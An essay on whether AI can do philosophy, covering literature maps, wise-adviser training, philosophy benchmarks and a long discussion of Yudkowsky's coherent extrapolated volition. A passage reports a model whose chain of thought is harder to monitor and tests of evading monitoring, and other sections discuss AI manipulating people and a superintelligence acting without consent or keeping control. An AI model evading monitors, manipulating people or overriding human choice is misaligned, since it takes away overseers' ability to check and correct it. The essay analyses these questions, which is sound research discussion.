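How much a school-meals contract should favour local jobs over price is partly a philosophical question. An auditor can check whether a tender went to the cheapest bidder, but no observation will show how much a job is worth compared with a better lunch. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call such questions conceptual, meaning roughly that nobody has access to the right answer or to an agreed method for finding it, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Whether people have free will is a conceptual question, but whether a chemical causes cancer is not, because experiments can settle it.

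Philosophy is the hardest test for an AI that thinks on people's behalf, because people can check its answers only by examining its arguments. A student can check a chatbot's equation by substituting a point into it, and a doctor can look again at a spot an AI has marked. But a daughter who asks an AI whether she may break a promise to her father can only examine the argument it gives her. Cooper and colleagues think this is still quite valuable, because people find it easier to agree about arguments than about conclusions. For example, philosophers have never settled whether utilitarianism is true, but most would accept that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness hardly matters to a utilitarian who has limited her theory to finite cases.

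### Maps of philosophy and artificial philosophers

Entrants to the 2024 competition on automating wisdom and philosophy disagreed about how much of this work AI should take over. Richard Yetter Chappell proposed the map of the philosophical literature that Manley gave as an example of AI improving human thinking. According to AI Impacts' summary, the map would position every paper from a large database by its contribution and citations, so that readers could see the main divisions in a debate. Chappell also hopes philosophers will get more credit for filling real gaps in the literature and less for getting papers past journal referees.

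In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Max Noichl describes a small working version. He collected 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI and had one language model pick out phrases that might name a philosophical position. A second, GPT-4o, then listed the positions each paper discussed, 6,059 in all. For each, it gave a definition, a score from −1 (the author argues against it) to 1 (the author argues for it), and the passage showing the author's stance. Noichl's software then placed papers on similar subjects close together but separated those that took opposite sides. On the resulting map, papers that defend the Chinese room argument, which holds that a computer could answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word, form a different cluster from papers that reject it.

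Noichl judged the map by whether it looked sensible to someone who knows the field, which is a fairly weak test. When a philosopher sets out a view in order to refute it, GPT-4o could mistake it for her own and put her on the wrong side. But GPT-4o also recorded the passage, so a reader who doubts a score can check the text. The reader still has to decide who is right about the Chinese room.

Noichl doubted that AI would soon produce philosophy worth reading. When he had language models debate each other, they mostly repeated commonplaces and had trouble applying an argument to an unfamiliar subject. He admitted that people who predict what AI cannot do often have to correct themselves within months. A few weeks after he finished writing, OpenAI released a model with much stronger reasoning, though he thought his argument still held. Working philosophers now have tools closer to his map.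 Daily Nous' *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* (2026) introduces one, built by two philosophers, that reviews the literature on a subject.

According to AI Impacts, Jimmy Alfonso Licon argues that philosophers who care about finding deep truths have a reason to help create artificial philosophers, which he expects to surpass the best human ones in many respects. He argues that people have outsourced tasks for thousands of years, and that these philosophers should be glad to outsource the search for truth to whoever does it best.

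His argument applies only to people who want the answer more than the understanding that comes from looking for it. Many philosophers want both, for reasons similar to those that make some of them uneasy about deferring to others on moral questions. The comparison with other outsourced work is also weaker than it seems, because people can judge a baker by tasting the bread, but they have to do some philosophy to judge an answer about free will.

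By 2026, academic philosophers were arguing about the use of AI in their own field. Kaufman (2026), in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, notes that philosophers on social media had spent a year discussing colleagues who embrace AI in their research. In the comments on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), one reader says the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes good points about AI-written papers that a human approves with little scrutiny. But the reader disputes his claim that human experts think differently from language models and better.

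### Training a wise adviser

Chris Leong, who won third prize in the competition, wants AI systems that advise people but leave them to decide and act. In *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, he compares four ways to build such systems, in what he calls "hot-takes".

| Approach | How it works | Leong's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Train a separate model on each of several people the developers consider wise | Getting enough good material, and those people's consent |
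| Direct | Train one model on human demonstrations and on ratings of how wise its answers are | The model learns to please its raters |
| Principled | Work out what wisdom is, then train a model on those principles | Nobody is likely to finish the first step |
| Scattergun | Have a model pick sayings and anecdotes from a fixed list | The advice is disconnected and hard to apply |

Leong prefers imitation, mainly because developers can check it more easily. Suppose they want an adviser for families like the one with the care decision, and choose a social worker with thirty years' experience for it to imitate. They train a model on her writing and on long conversations about her past cases, then show her its advice on a new case and ask whether she would have said the same, which she can answer in a minute. Under the direct approach, raters would have to judge whether the advice was wise, which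 may not become clear for years, and they might rate highly whatever sounded thoughtful.

But the social worker can confirm only that the model resembles her. The developers decided that she was wise, and other people might have chosen someone else. Leong accepts this but replies that the direct approach involves choices that are just as subjective and harder to see. People readily argue about who counts as wise, but few would ask who rated a chatbot's answers.

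Leong also expects people to trust imitations less blindly. If the social worker's model recommends a trial stay, a geriatrician's recommends a care home and a priest's recommends keeping the promise, the daughter can see that wise people disagree and that she has to choose. Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments accepted most of the wrong answers from a single confident chatbot, and three chatbots that disagreed might have made them think harder. Leong offers no experimental evidence for this, and someone short of time could follow the majority.

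Leong sees another advantage in keeping the advisers separate. Warren Buffett may give wise advice about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual development, but someone who mixed their principles could end up with a foolish plan. A model trained on ratings from many people is likely to mix principles in this way. Linh Chi Nguyen, one of the competition's judges, found Leong's comparison useful but was not convinced that imitation is the best of the four.

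### Reasoning that people can check

A good social worker may say "don't move him yet" without being able to explain why. Her colleagues might still trust her because they have seen her hunches turn out well. An AI trained to imitate her could say the same thing without having her record. Advice of this sort led Oscar Delaney, another entrant, to prefer AI whose reasoning people can check, and Manley agreed. Manley also doubted that making AI wise would help much with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, though he thought systems that reason carefully and legibly about human values might be an exception.

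Both men wanted legible reasoning from AI, but this has recently become harder to get. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well people can monitor the model's chain of thought (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

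OpenAI says its evidence that such models can evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which it told the model to try. It found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Although Astra's reasoning may be harder to read, OpenAI's tests suggest that it breaks security and safety restrictions less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some safety researchers worry more about what other companies will do next. Astra uses looped transformers, which can pass information through the same layers several times before the model produces any text. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that OpenAI's example would make the technique normal, and that later models might reason in ways nobody could read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

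If an AI's chain of thought were unreadable, people could still judge its philosophical arguments by what is on the page, as they do with Kant's, but this would be a weaker check than it is for a mathematical proof. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it. A philosophical argument usually relies on premises that merely seem right, and on which considerations the writer chose to mention. If the AI could write an equally persuasive essay for the opposite conclusion, a reader learns little from its having written this one.

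If the AI showed its reasoning, she might be able to tell whether it had considered both sides or had started from the answer she seemed to want. If it didn't, she could ask it for the best case for keeping the promise and the best case for breaking it, and compare them. This would protect her from a one-sided essay, but she would be doing much of the philosophy herself. Delaney and Manley would probably welcome that, but Licon's philosophers would have outsourced less than they hoped.

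### Questions people cannot answer for an AI

People can only check reasoning they can follow. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith argues that AI systems will face some philosophical questions that people cannot answer for them. Carlsmith works at Anthropic and helped write Claude's constitution, but he published the essay as his own view.

He starts from how people extend their concepts. They learn what "knowledge" or "wrong" means from familiar cases and then have to apply the word to unfamiliar ones. One old theory defines knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose a woman reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true, and she has a good reason for it, but most people would deny that she knows the time. A philosopher looking for reflective equilibrium then has to revise the theory or give up the intuition.

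AI researchers have a similar problem when a model encounters cases unlike those it was trained on. Developers may train an AI to be honest and to avoid manipulating people, but a much more capable system will face choices its training didn't cover. It will have to work out what honesty requires in those cases, which is a philosophical task. If it does this badly, its training may not keep it honest.

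Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Most people would count brainwashing as manipulation and a plain statement of fact as acceptable, but they have no clear view about emotional rhetoric. A highly capable AI could predict how people will react to its possible actions far better than an advertiser or a parent can, so it would constantly face doubtful cases. Often it could not just ask people, because the situation might be too complicated for anyone to understand or there might be no time. Asking can also influence the answer. Suppose an AI wonders whether it would be fair to show the daughter a video of old people recovering from falls. It can predict that she will say yes if it first reminds her of her father's last fall and no if it first reminds her of her promise, so any way it puts the question will steer her.

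Carlsmith thinks that if AI systems systematically manipulated people, the result would be an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. So he concludes that AI systems must be able to judge for themselves what counts as manipulation in cases people cannot understand, and to do so in a way people would endorse.

Carlsmith calls this "human-like" philosophy because there may be no objectively correct answer to questions such as whether scientists may experiment on pigs, or how far existing moral ideas should stretch to cover such a case. People may still care that AI extends those ideas the way they would, rather than in some other equally consistent way. Teaching an AI to do this would be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it physics. Different people would extend the same ideas differently, and Carlsmith does not try to say whose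 way should count.

Carlsmith divides the task into capability, which means being good at the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection, and disposition, which means actually doing it. A skilled con artist has the capability without the disposition, since he knows which of his tactics his victims would object to. Carlsmith expects capability to arrive eventually, because a system better than people at everything will also be better at this. He therefore regards disposition as the main problem, though he notes that the timing of capability could matter a great deal.

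Carlsmith also thinks that some people exaggerate the role of philosophy in AI safety. Nobody needs a subtle theory to see that an AI should not kill everyone or lie about its motives. People often get philosophical questions wrong, from the status of a foetus to whether a hot dog is a sandwich, and society still functions. Developers could first build systems that avoid obviously dangerous behaviour, then use them to help with the subtler questions. Questions about manipulation are an exception, because those systems could already manipulate the researchers working with them.

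This is a strong argument that AI will have to do some philosophy without people, even if people would rather do it all themselves. It is less clear how anyone would know whether the AI had done it well. Carlsmith's standard is what people would endorse on reflection, but an AI could shape what they endorse by manipulating them, and months of relying on a chatbot might shape it too. Carlsmith suggests several kinds of research that could help, including collecting real-life examples of people applying a principle to a new case, and letting AI systems reflect on their own values in a contained setting to see what they conclude.

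### Will philosophy lag behind?

Carlsmith's remark about timing is close to the central worry of Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography. Dai's interest moved from puzzles in probability to decision theory, and then to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai asks why almost nobody else is working on whether AI will be philosophically competent. He describes conversations with four people, which did not convince him that humanity is handling the problem. One expects early advanced AI to make it possible to copy human minds into computers and leave the philosophy to the copies. Another has a solution but is too busy to publish it. A third keeps the problem in the back of their mind, and a fourth thinks it is important but is better suited to other work.

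In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Dai discussed whether the wisdom of the most advanced AI will inevitably lag behind its abilities in coding, mathematics and science. One reason to expect a lag is that developers can test programs and check proofs automatically, which lets them reward a model for millions of correct attempts. To do the same for philosophy, they would need a reliable way to recognise good philosophy, and Dai reports that he has made little progress towards one. If the lag were large, AI could give people powerful new technologies some years before it could help them think about whether to use them.

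One commenter replied that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without contact with reality, and learn more about philosophy by building a company than by thinking in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions building a company had ever answered. Such experience helps with questions about institutions or why people act as they do, but a company's success cannot show whether people living a thousand years from now matter as much as people alive today. The commenter also suspected that there may be no right way to do philosophy. Another reader pointed out that this would make Dai's problem more urgent, because people would then have to decide which ways they endorse before leaving the work to machines.

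Until recently nobody had much data on whether AI lagged, or by how much. AI Impacts reports that Bradford Saad, a philosopher who judged the 2024 competition, asked for tests of AI systems' philosophical reasoning. Nguyen, his fellow judge, then helped Cooper and Oesterheld build one. They collected 951 critiques of short arguments about subjects such as ethics, the mind, politics and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as how important the point it attacked was and how well the attack succeeded, and also gave it an overall score.

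One of the arguments claims to show that a statement about what someone ought to do can follow from plain facts:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that line 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because line 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better critique is that line 2 is partly a moral claim, because if all her beliefs are true, her moral beliefs are true too. The experts gave this one between 0.95 and 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9, one of its largest mistakes on the test. Its explanation was that the premise "smuggles in" a moral claim, and it didn't address whether reporting a belief is the same as holding it.

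Cooper and colleagues compared models using pairs of critiques of the same argument. A model lost nothing if it ranked a pair in the same order as Emery Cooper, the main expert. If it reversed the order, it lost the difference between her two scores, so a model that preferred the bad Aunt Dahlia critique to the good one would lose a full point. The table shows the average loss for some of the models.

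| Judge | Average loss per pair |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 |

These results partly support both sides. Models that were better in general were usually also better at judging philosophical arguments, which counts against the fear that philosophy will be left behind altogether. But letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. It lowered the loss of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112, and most such changes could be due to chance. Extra reasoning had brought rapid progress in mathematics and coding. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers had trained models to reason mainly on problems with checkable answers, and that the skill did not carry over to philosophy.

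The test has weaknesses, which they acknowledge. AI-written critiques were more often bad, and the long critiques they wrote themselves were nearly always good, so a model could score well partly by recognising the style. The ranking also depends on how reliable one expert's judgement is. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the test doesn't show whether Astra or its rivals have closed the gap.

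Judging a critique is also easier than writing a good one. *From Text to Discovery*, a 2026 review of language models in research, describes earlier work in which GPT-3 imitated philosophers such as Daniel Dennett. Experts could tell the imitations from the originals more often than chance, but less reliably than researchers had expected. That showed how well the model could copy a style, but a convincing imitation need not contain a good argument. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) describes a benchmark from October of that year that is closer to practical use. Three annotators with legal training answered fourteen questions about the philosophy behind each of 220 American judicial opinions. The benchmark tests whether models understand different views of what law is and can apply them to legal reasoning, not whether a judge's philosophy is correct.

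### Learning from questions that have answers

The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful than Dai. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, written as a visiting scholar at Forethought, he gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they can't, he thinks AI would probably get closer to the right answers than people do. Current models seem to him to answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but not as well as doctoral students.

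He is hopeful mainly because people already know things they can't verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with false memories and fossils. Evolution selected people for having children, and their ability to do philosophy came as a by-product. Developers could aim at that ability directly, so he expects AI to have more of it.

The comparison works best for beliefs that almost nobody doubts. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a probability puzzle, but he admits that others disagree. An AI with as much philosophical ability as people, or somewhat more, might therefore avoid silly mistakes without settling the hard disputes. He accepts that this could happen but would still prefer such an AI's judgement to the usual human judgement.

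He describes two plans for going further. The first is a ladder, which relies on people recognising better philosophy than they can write. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, regardless of their conclusions, and developers would use the grades to train better systems. Those systems would grade the next generation, and so on.

Each step of the ladder has to reward real improvement rather than something that resembles it, such as confident prose or neat distinctions. If each step had an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that ten steps all succeeded would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. After the first few steps, no human could tell which ones had failed. According to Forethought, its researcher Fin Moorhouse doubts that systems grading one another would work as well as the plan needs. Bentham's Bulldog himself raises a different problem. An ideal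 Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree, in which case the ladder would improve the philosophers on both sides without resolving their disagreement.

The second plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, tries to work around the lack of checkable answers in philosophy. Developers would train several very capable AI systems to reason in different ways. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, another to simple general principles, and a third might stay close to the data even if its theories became complicated. The developers would test them all on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to the most successful systems. Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan, but warns that good reasoning about checkable questions may differ from good reasoning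 about uncheckable ones.

To see how the plan could fail, suppose two of the systems reason identically about facts, but when a moral principle conflicts with a strong intuition about a particular case, one keeps the principle and the other keeps the intuition. Forecasting elections and predicting chemical reactions would never reveal this difference, so both systems would get the same score. Yet they could give opposite answers about whether the daughter may break her promise, and the test would provide no reason to prefer either. The test could even mislead, because a system that learns to distrust intuitions because they are often wrong in physics might distrust them in ethics too, where they may be some of the best evidence people have.

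The plan would still be useful for the many parts of philosophical reasoning that do appear elsewhere, such as spotting an invalid inference, noticing an ambiguous word or being suitably unsure. Carlsmith similarly recommends training AI in forecasting, logic and law to improve its philosophy. Cooper and colleagues' findings on extra reasoning suggest that developers shouldn't count on these skills carrying over by themselves and would have to measure whether they do.

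Bentham's Bulldog also suggests looking for agreement among AI systems. If systems trained in different ways all reached the same conclusion, that would be some evidence that it was true. The evidence would be stronger if they had learned from different sources, but they would probably all have been trained on much the same texts, so their agreement might only reflect what most human authors already thought. If developers trained ten models on the writings of ancient Greece, all ten might agree that slavery was acceptable.

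A better test could use the history of philosophy. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, and most philosophers came to accept them. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before 1963, ask it what is wrong with the theory, and see whether it finds a similar counterexample. They could repeat this with other arguments that changed many philosophers' minds. As Carlsmith points out, a consensus among philosophers can be mistaken, so passing the test would show that a model can find arguments people later accept, but not that those arguments are right.

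## An AI that works out what humanity would want

An AI that could find the arguments people will later accept might also predict what they will later value. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed making such a prediction the goal of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He wanted it to act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, rather than on their present wishes or its programmers' morals.

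His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred decides on box A and asks a friend for it, but the friend knows that the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Extrapolating a volition means working out what an improved version of a person would choose. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what the improved versions of everyone would agree on.

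### What the machine would have to model

The definition imagines people improved in four ways. To work out what people would want if they *knew more*, the machine needs a model of what each person believes and how the truth would change their choices. This is easy in the case of Fred and the diamond. It is harder if Fred refuses even to discuss whether he might be wrong, but would be indignant to find box A empty.

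*Thought faster* also covers thinking better. Suppose someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. He already has the facts he needs, so the machine has to model his reasoning and predict which of his mistakes he would notice with more time.

The example for *were more the people we wished we were* also uses Fred. He decides to kill Steve and says it's because Steve hurts people. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up this reason to justify himself. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. The plan would horrify a Fred with less hatred, so the machine leaves the murder out of his volition. To do this, it has to know which of his desires Fred would like to lose.

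Yudkowsky includes the last improvement, *had grown up farther together*, because people don't develop alone. The machine would have to model how people across the whole of humanity teach, persuade and shame one another. In the care decision, it would model the daughter's years of learning about old age and the arguments in which she, her brother and her father changed one another's minds.

The result should approximate the opinions each person would hold after gaining new knowledge, thinking for a year, and growing up for another fifty. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to compute this. He thinks a rough model might be enough, since a whole population can be easier to predict than one person. He also says that a very detailed model of a person might itself be a person, and leaves that problem for later.

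### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can make an extrapolation unreliable or hard to accept.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the care decision |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The person could end up wanting several different things | The father might come to love a care home or hate it, depending on whom he met there |
| Muddle | The person's wishes conflict | He would resent having a carer in the house and resent being left without one |
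| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the result to him as he is now | He would agree at once to remove a loose rug, but might need months of argument to accept a carer |

If the wishes the AI works out are very distant from a person's present ones, he wouldn't even be annoyed by the result, because he couldn't understand it. Yudkowsky would let such wishes stop things more easily than start them. Suppose people's far-future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can grasp. The machine shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

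Agreement also depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, not just on how many people share them. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. If the wishes are too chaotic to predict, the machine must not guess, but should ask a programmer or shut down safely. By the time Yudkowsky published, however, he doubted whether the first version should include all his rules about agreement, because they might make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct.

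### Why not write in today's values?

One reason to have an AI work out what humanity would want is that today's values may be wrong. Yudkowsky points out that American buses were racially segregated within living memory, and that later generations may be just as appalled by something people now consider harmless. If programmers write their own principles into a machine too powerful to correct, any mistakes in those principles may be permanent.

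Any list of principles would also be incomplete. People have hundreds of drives, and a machine given only ten principles would ignore everything they left out. It might, for example, keep everyone from harm by taking away their freedom.

Yudkowsky also thinks programmers have no right to more influence over the future than anyone else. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who can build a superintelligence but are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in their position. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, since he would refuse, so they look for advice that would correct even someone they consider deeply mistaken. The best advice they can find is to extrapolate everybody's wishes, which gives them reason to do the same.

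*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) cites this story as an example of the unhelpful assumption that humanity has one hidden goal for AI to discover. In the paper's account, the two sides find that they share a single extrapolated volition. But in Yudkowsky's version they agree only on a procedure, and the terrorists still expect it to lead to Islam. The story gives enemies a reason to accept the same procedure, without showing that it will produce an answer.

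The philosopher Nick Bostrom supports a similar approach. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006), he holds that a superintelligence could easily surpass people at moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking well. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues that people should defer to such a mind whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than theirs. He considers the choice of its goal one of the hardest questions its designers face, so he argues that they should specify how to find the goal and let the machine find it, which he calls indirect normativity. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, describes this as outsourcing the hard intellectual work to the AI.

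This argument is strong wherever there is something to know. But the designers would still have to choose, without the machine's help, whether to ask it what humanity would want, what is morally right, or what would make people happiest. As Yudkowsky admits, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

### Growing wiser in a model

An AI that books a care home makes one decision for the daughter. A machine that implemented coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would also do the learning, arguing and regretting that might have led her to decide differently. Its model of her could become wiser over fifty years, but the daughter herself would only find that the machine had acted on the result. CEV cultivates wisdom on people's behalf more clearly than any other proposal. That wisdom would develop from their own wishes, but they would not have what Aristotle called practical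 wisdom, because they would not have had the experience it requires.

People might not get the machine's reasons either. Yudkowsky guesses that the machine would harm people by arguing with them or even showing its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies instead of asking it for one. Manley wanted philosophical AI to show its whole chain of reasoning and hoped it would improve people's own thinking, whereas Yudkowsky fears that it would replace their thinking. Hiding the reasoning might protect people's independence of mind, but then they couldn't check it for mistakes.

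Yudkowsky wouldn't allow people to treat one another this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his decision, because people predict one another badly and are too ready to interfere with others for their own good. By this rule, the daughter may not move her father against his will because she thinks a wiser version of him would agree. Yudkowsky allows the machine to go further because granting a dangerous wish, even after a warning, could be little better than murder. This exception depends on the machine predicting people far better than they predict each other, and on its builders not passing on their own urge to interfere.

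### Two orders of learning

Even perfect prediction may not yield a single answer. Suppose the machine models the daughter as she reads hospital statistics and a collection of diaries, both about families like hers. The statistics show that families who follow their strongest feelings often make choices that lead to more injuries. The diaries are by old people whose families broke a promise and moved them. At first, she gives her promise and her father's safety equal weight, 50 points each.

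If she reads the statistics first, she learns to distrust strong feelings about a single case, and the promise drops to 20 points. The diaries then move her, but she has learned to discount moving stories, so the promise rises only to 30. If she reads the diaries first, she learns that figures can leave out what matters most to the people they describe, and the promise rises to 80. When she then reads the statistics, she sees them as a careful measurement of the wrong thing, so the promise falls only to 70.

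| Order | Start | After first reading | After second reading | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics, then diaries | 50 | 20 | 30 | Break the promise |
| Diaries, then statistics | 50 | 80 | 70 | Keep the promise |

The numbers are invented, but each step is reasonable. Both versions of her have read the same pages and would endorse how they reached their views. If the machine told them about each other, the first could object that the second was swayed by sad stories before she learned to be careful with them, and the second could object that the first started counting before she knew what to count.

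The order in which someone learns facts doesn't have to affect what they conclude. Suppose one medical test triples the odds that the father will fall again and a second, independent test halves them. If the odds start at 1 to 1, they end at 1.5 to 1 whichever result comes first. The order matters for the daughter's values because her first reading changes the standard by which she judges the second.

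The machine could average the two results, but averaging would be its designers' choice. It could also ask which order she would prefer, since Yudkowsky wants volitions "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The daughter may have no preference today, and each later version of her would choose the order that produced her. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a reference page on Yudkowsky's ethics, would count only changes of mind that come from arguments people would accept as valid, rather than from something like a visual pattern that hacked the brain. This rule wouldn't help here, because statistics and diaries are both legitimate things to learn from.

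Yudkowsky expects people to agree more in their wishes as they improve, because many disagreements depend on factual mistakes or poor reasoning. He also expects rival groups' hatreds to cancel out, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up. If the first attempt produces no agreement, he would allow the machine to try one other order of evaluation. But if everyone learned in the same order, two different orders might produce strong agreement on opposite conclusions, and the machine would act on the conclusion it reached first. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions could lead to different stable results, as long as people end up somewhere good to live.

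Some of the daughter's values in the example don't depend on the path. Neither version of her would lie to her father or leave him lying on the kitchen floor. A machine that acted only on conclusions common to every reasonable order could prevent such things but couldn't give guidance on the promise. Some recent work on AI alignment doesn't look for a single answer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences change too much with time and context to be the target for an AI with a broad role. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims at human flourishing without assuming that it has a coherent endpoint.

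### Whose wishes count

The machine would start from the wishes of everyone now alive. Yudkowsky's later Arbital page on the idea, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, explains why the proposal leaves out the wishes of animals and the dead. If people would want to protect animals after more thought, the machine would protect them anyway. If not, including animals from the start could be a permanent mistake.

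By the same reasoning, the machine's builders could extrapolate only themselves and trust their wiser selves to care about everyone else. Arbital's main reply is that other living people could withdraw their support or fight for control, whereas animals and the dead cannot. But isolated tribes and small children can't fight either, and the page includes them, partly because ignoring them would be unkind. So the boundary depends on both fairness and political convenience. One reader comments that giving everyone equal weight is an odd way to avoid conflict, because it greatly reduces the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved.

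Equal weight could also go badly for minorities. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of people were still selfish however far the machine extrapolated them, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He rejects a bill of rights as a safeguard because he thinks he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong. Arbital later suggests a check in which the machine would extrapolate the project's contributors separately and let them accept or reject the result for everyone. If they rejected it, the machine would try again without the parts of people that would ignore others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors rejected that too, the machine would shut down. This check would protect against a cruel majority, but it would give the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

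*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, objects that CEV bases all of an AI's values on what people would want. If the AI concluded that an idealised humanity would approve of kind lies, it would lie. The paper proposes making honesty a fixed requirement that no extrapolated wish could override. It would also require accuracy and competence, which people can already check against outside facts, unlike a prediction of what humanity would want. But somebody would have to choose the fixed requirements, which is what Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

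### Agreement that nobody gave

Suppose the machine correctly predicts that the father would agree to move into a care home after ten years of thought. He hasn't done that thinking or agreed to the move, so the prediction doesn't give anyone his permission.

A doctor may treat an unconscious patient according to what he would want, but only because she can't ask him. Humanity is conscious and can object. Yudkowsky himself denies that CEV has any moral authority, and says he would have no duty to change his opinions to match it. His later theory, as presented on Arbital, does give a person's own extrapolated conclusions a kind of authority. It identifies what is right, for each person, with what they would conclude after ideal reflection, so a reliable report of that conclusion would be evidence about right and wrong. Even then, the father would not have consented just by learning something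 about what he ought to do. And humanity's combined volition might conflict with his own.

The case for acting without agreement is strongest in an emergency. If an AI could prevent a pandemic tomorrow, few people would want it to wait until everyone had spent fifty years thinking. The case is much weaker when the AI is deciding how people should live over the following century.

### Humans who serve ants

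The four improvements assume that a person could become much wiser and still be the same person in the ways that matter. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer tests this assumption by supposing that ants had been able to make humans serve them, and describes the results in seven fictional memoirs by the humans.

In one scenario, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters, as ants might wish, but never study disease, so the colonies die of an infection. In another, the humans find killing anteaters so satisfying that they farm anteaters in order to kill them. In the last, the humans try to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. The council's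 members disagree about how to interpret the ants and have no way to ask them.

Conitzer doubts that the council's question has a meaning, because an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant. If the council gave up on the question and maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own ideas about what is good for them. A superintelligence might face the same problem with people, whose concepts might not cover the options it could see.

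People may differ from ants here, because they have language and science and can keep learning. Conitzer finds it plausible that human understanding has further to go, but sees no reason to be confident that it could reach everything a superintelligence might understand. He notes that even quantum physics is still unintuitive to most people after a century. He also thinks people could be more comfortable leaving matters to a superintelligence if there are moral facts for it to discover. But the superintelligence would then be doing what is right, which might not be what people want.

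The ant problem is much less serious for CEV when a machine uses methods nobody understands to protect things people already value, such as their children's lives, than when it pursues goals nobody could understand. Ants can't understand an antifungal drug, but they behave as though they want the colony to survive, and the drug helps it survive. But nothing in an ant's life indicates whether it would like near-light-speed travel.

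### Keeping humanity in charge

Yudkowsky wants CEV to be used narrowly. He guesses that people would want "emergency first aid" rather than a machine that did their work or decided their future. Ideally, he thinks, the machine would set a few background rules that everyone could learn, somewhat like laws of nature, and leave people to run their own lives. The first version would only be a starting point. If it found that people's extrapolated wishes included not being governed by such wishes, it would replace itself or shut down.

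He also expects people to take over as they mature. Once their actual decisions matched their volitions, they could decide by direct vote. He therefore argues that humanity would never hand its destiny to an outside power. But the machine would judge when people's decisions were good enough to count, so it would stay in control until then, like a guardian who promises a child control of her money once he decides she is ready.

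Yudkowsky considers having a "Last Judge" check the result before the machine acts. This broad-minded person would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. But an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended, and still be so disgusted by interracial marriage that he vetoed the whole future. Without a judge, though, a terrible mistake by the machine might go unnoticed. Yudkowsky would let the programmers shut the machine down before the final start, but not steer it.

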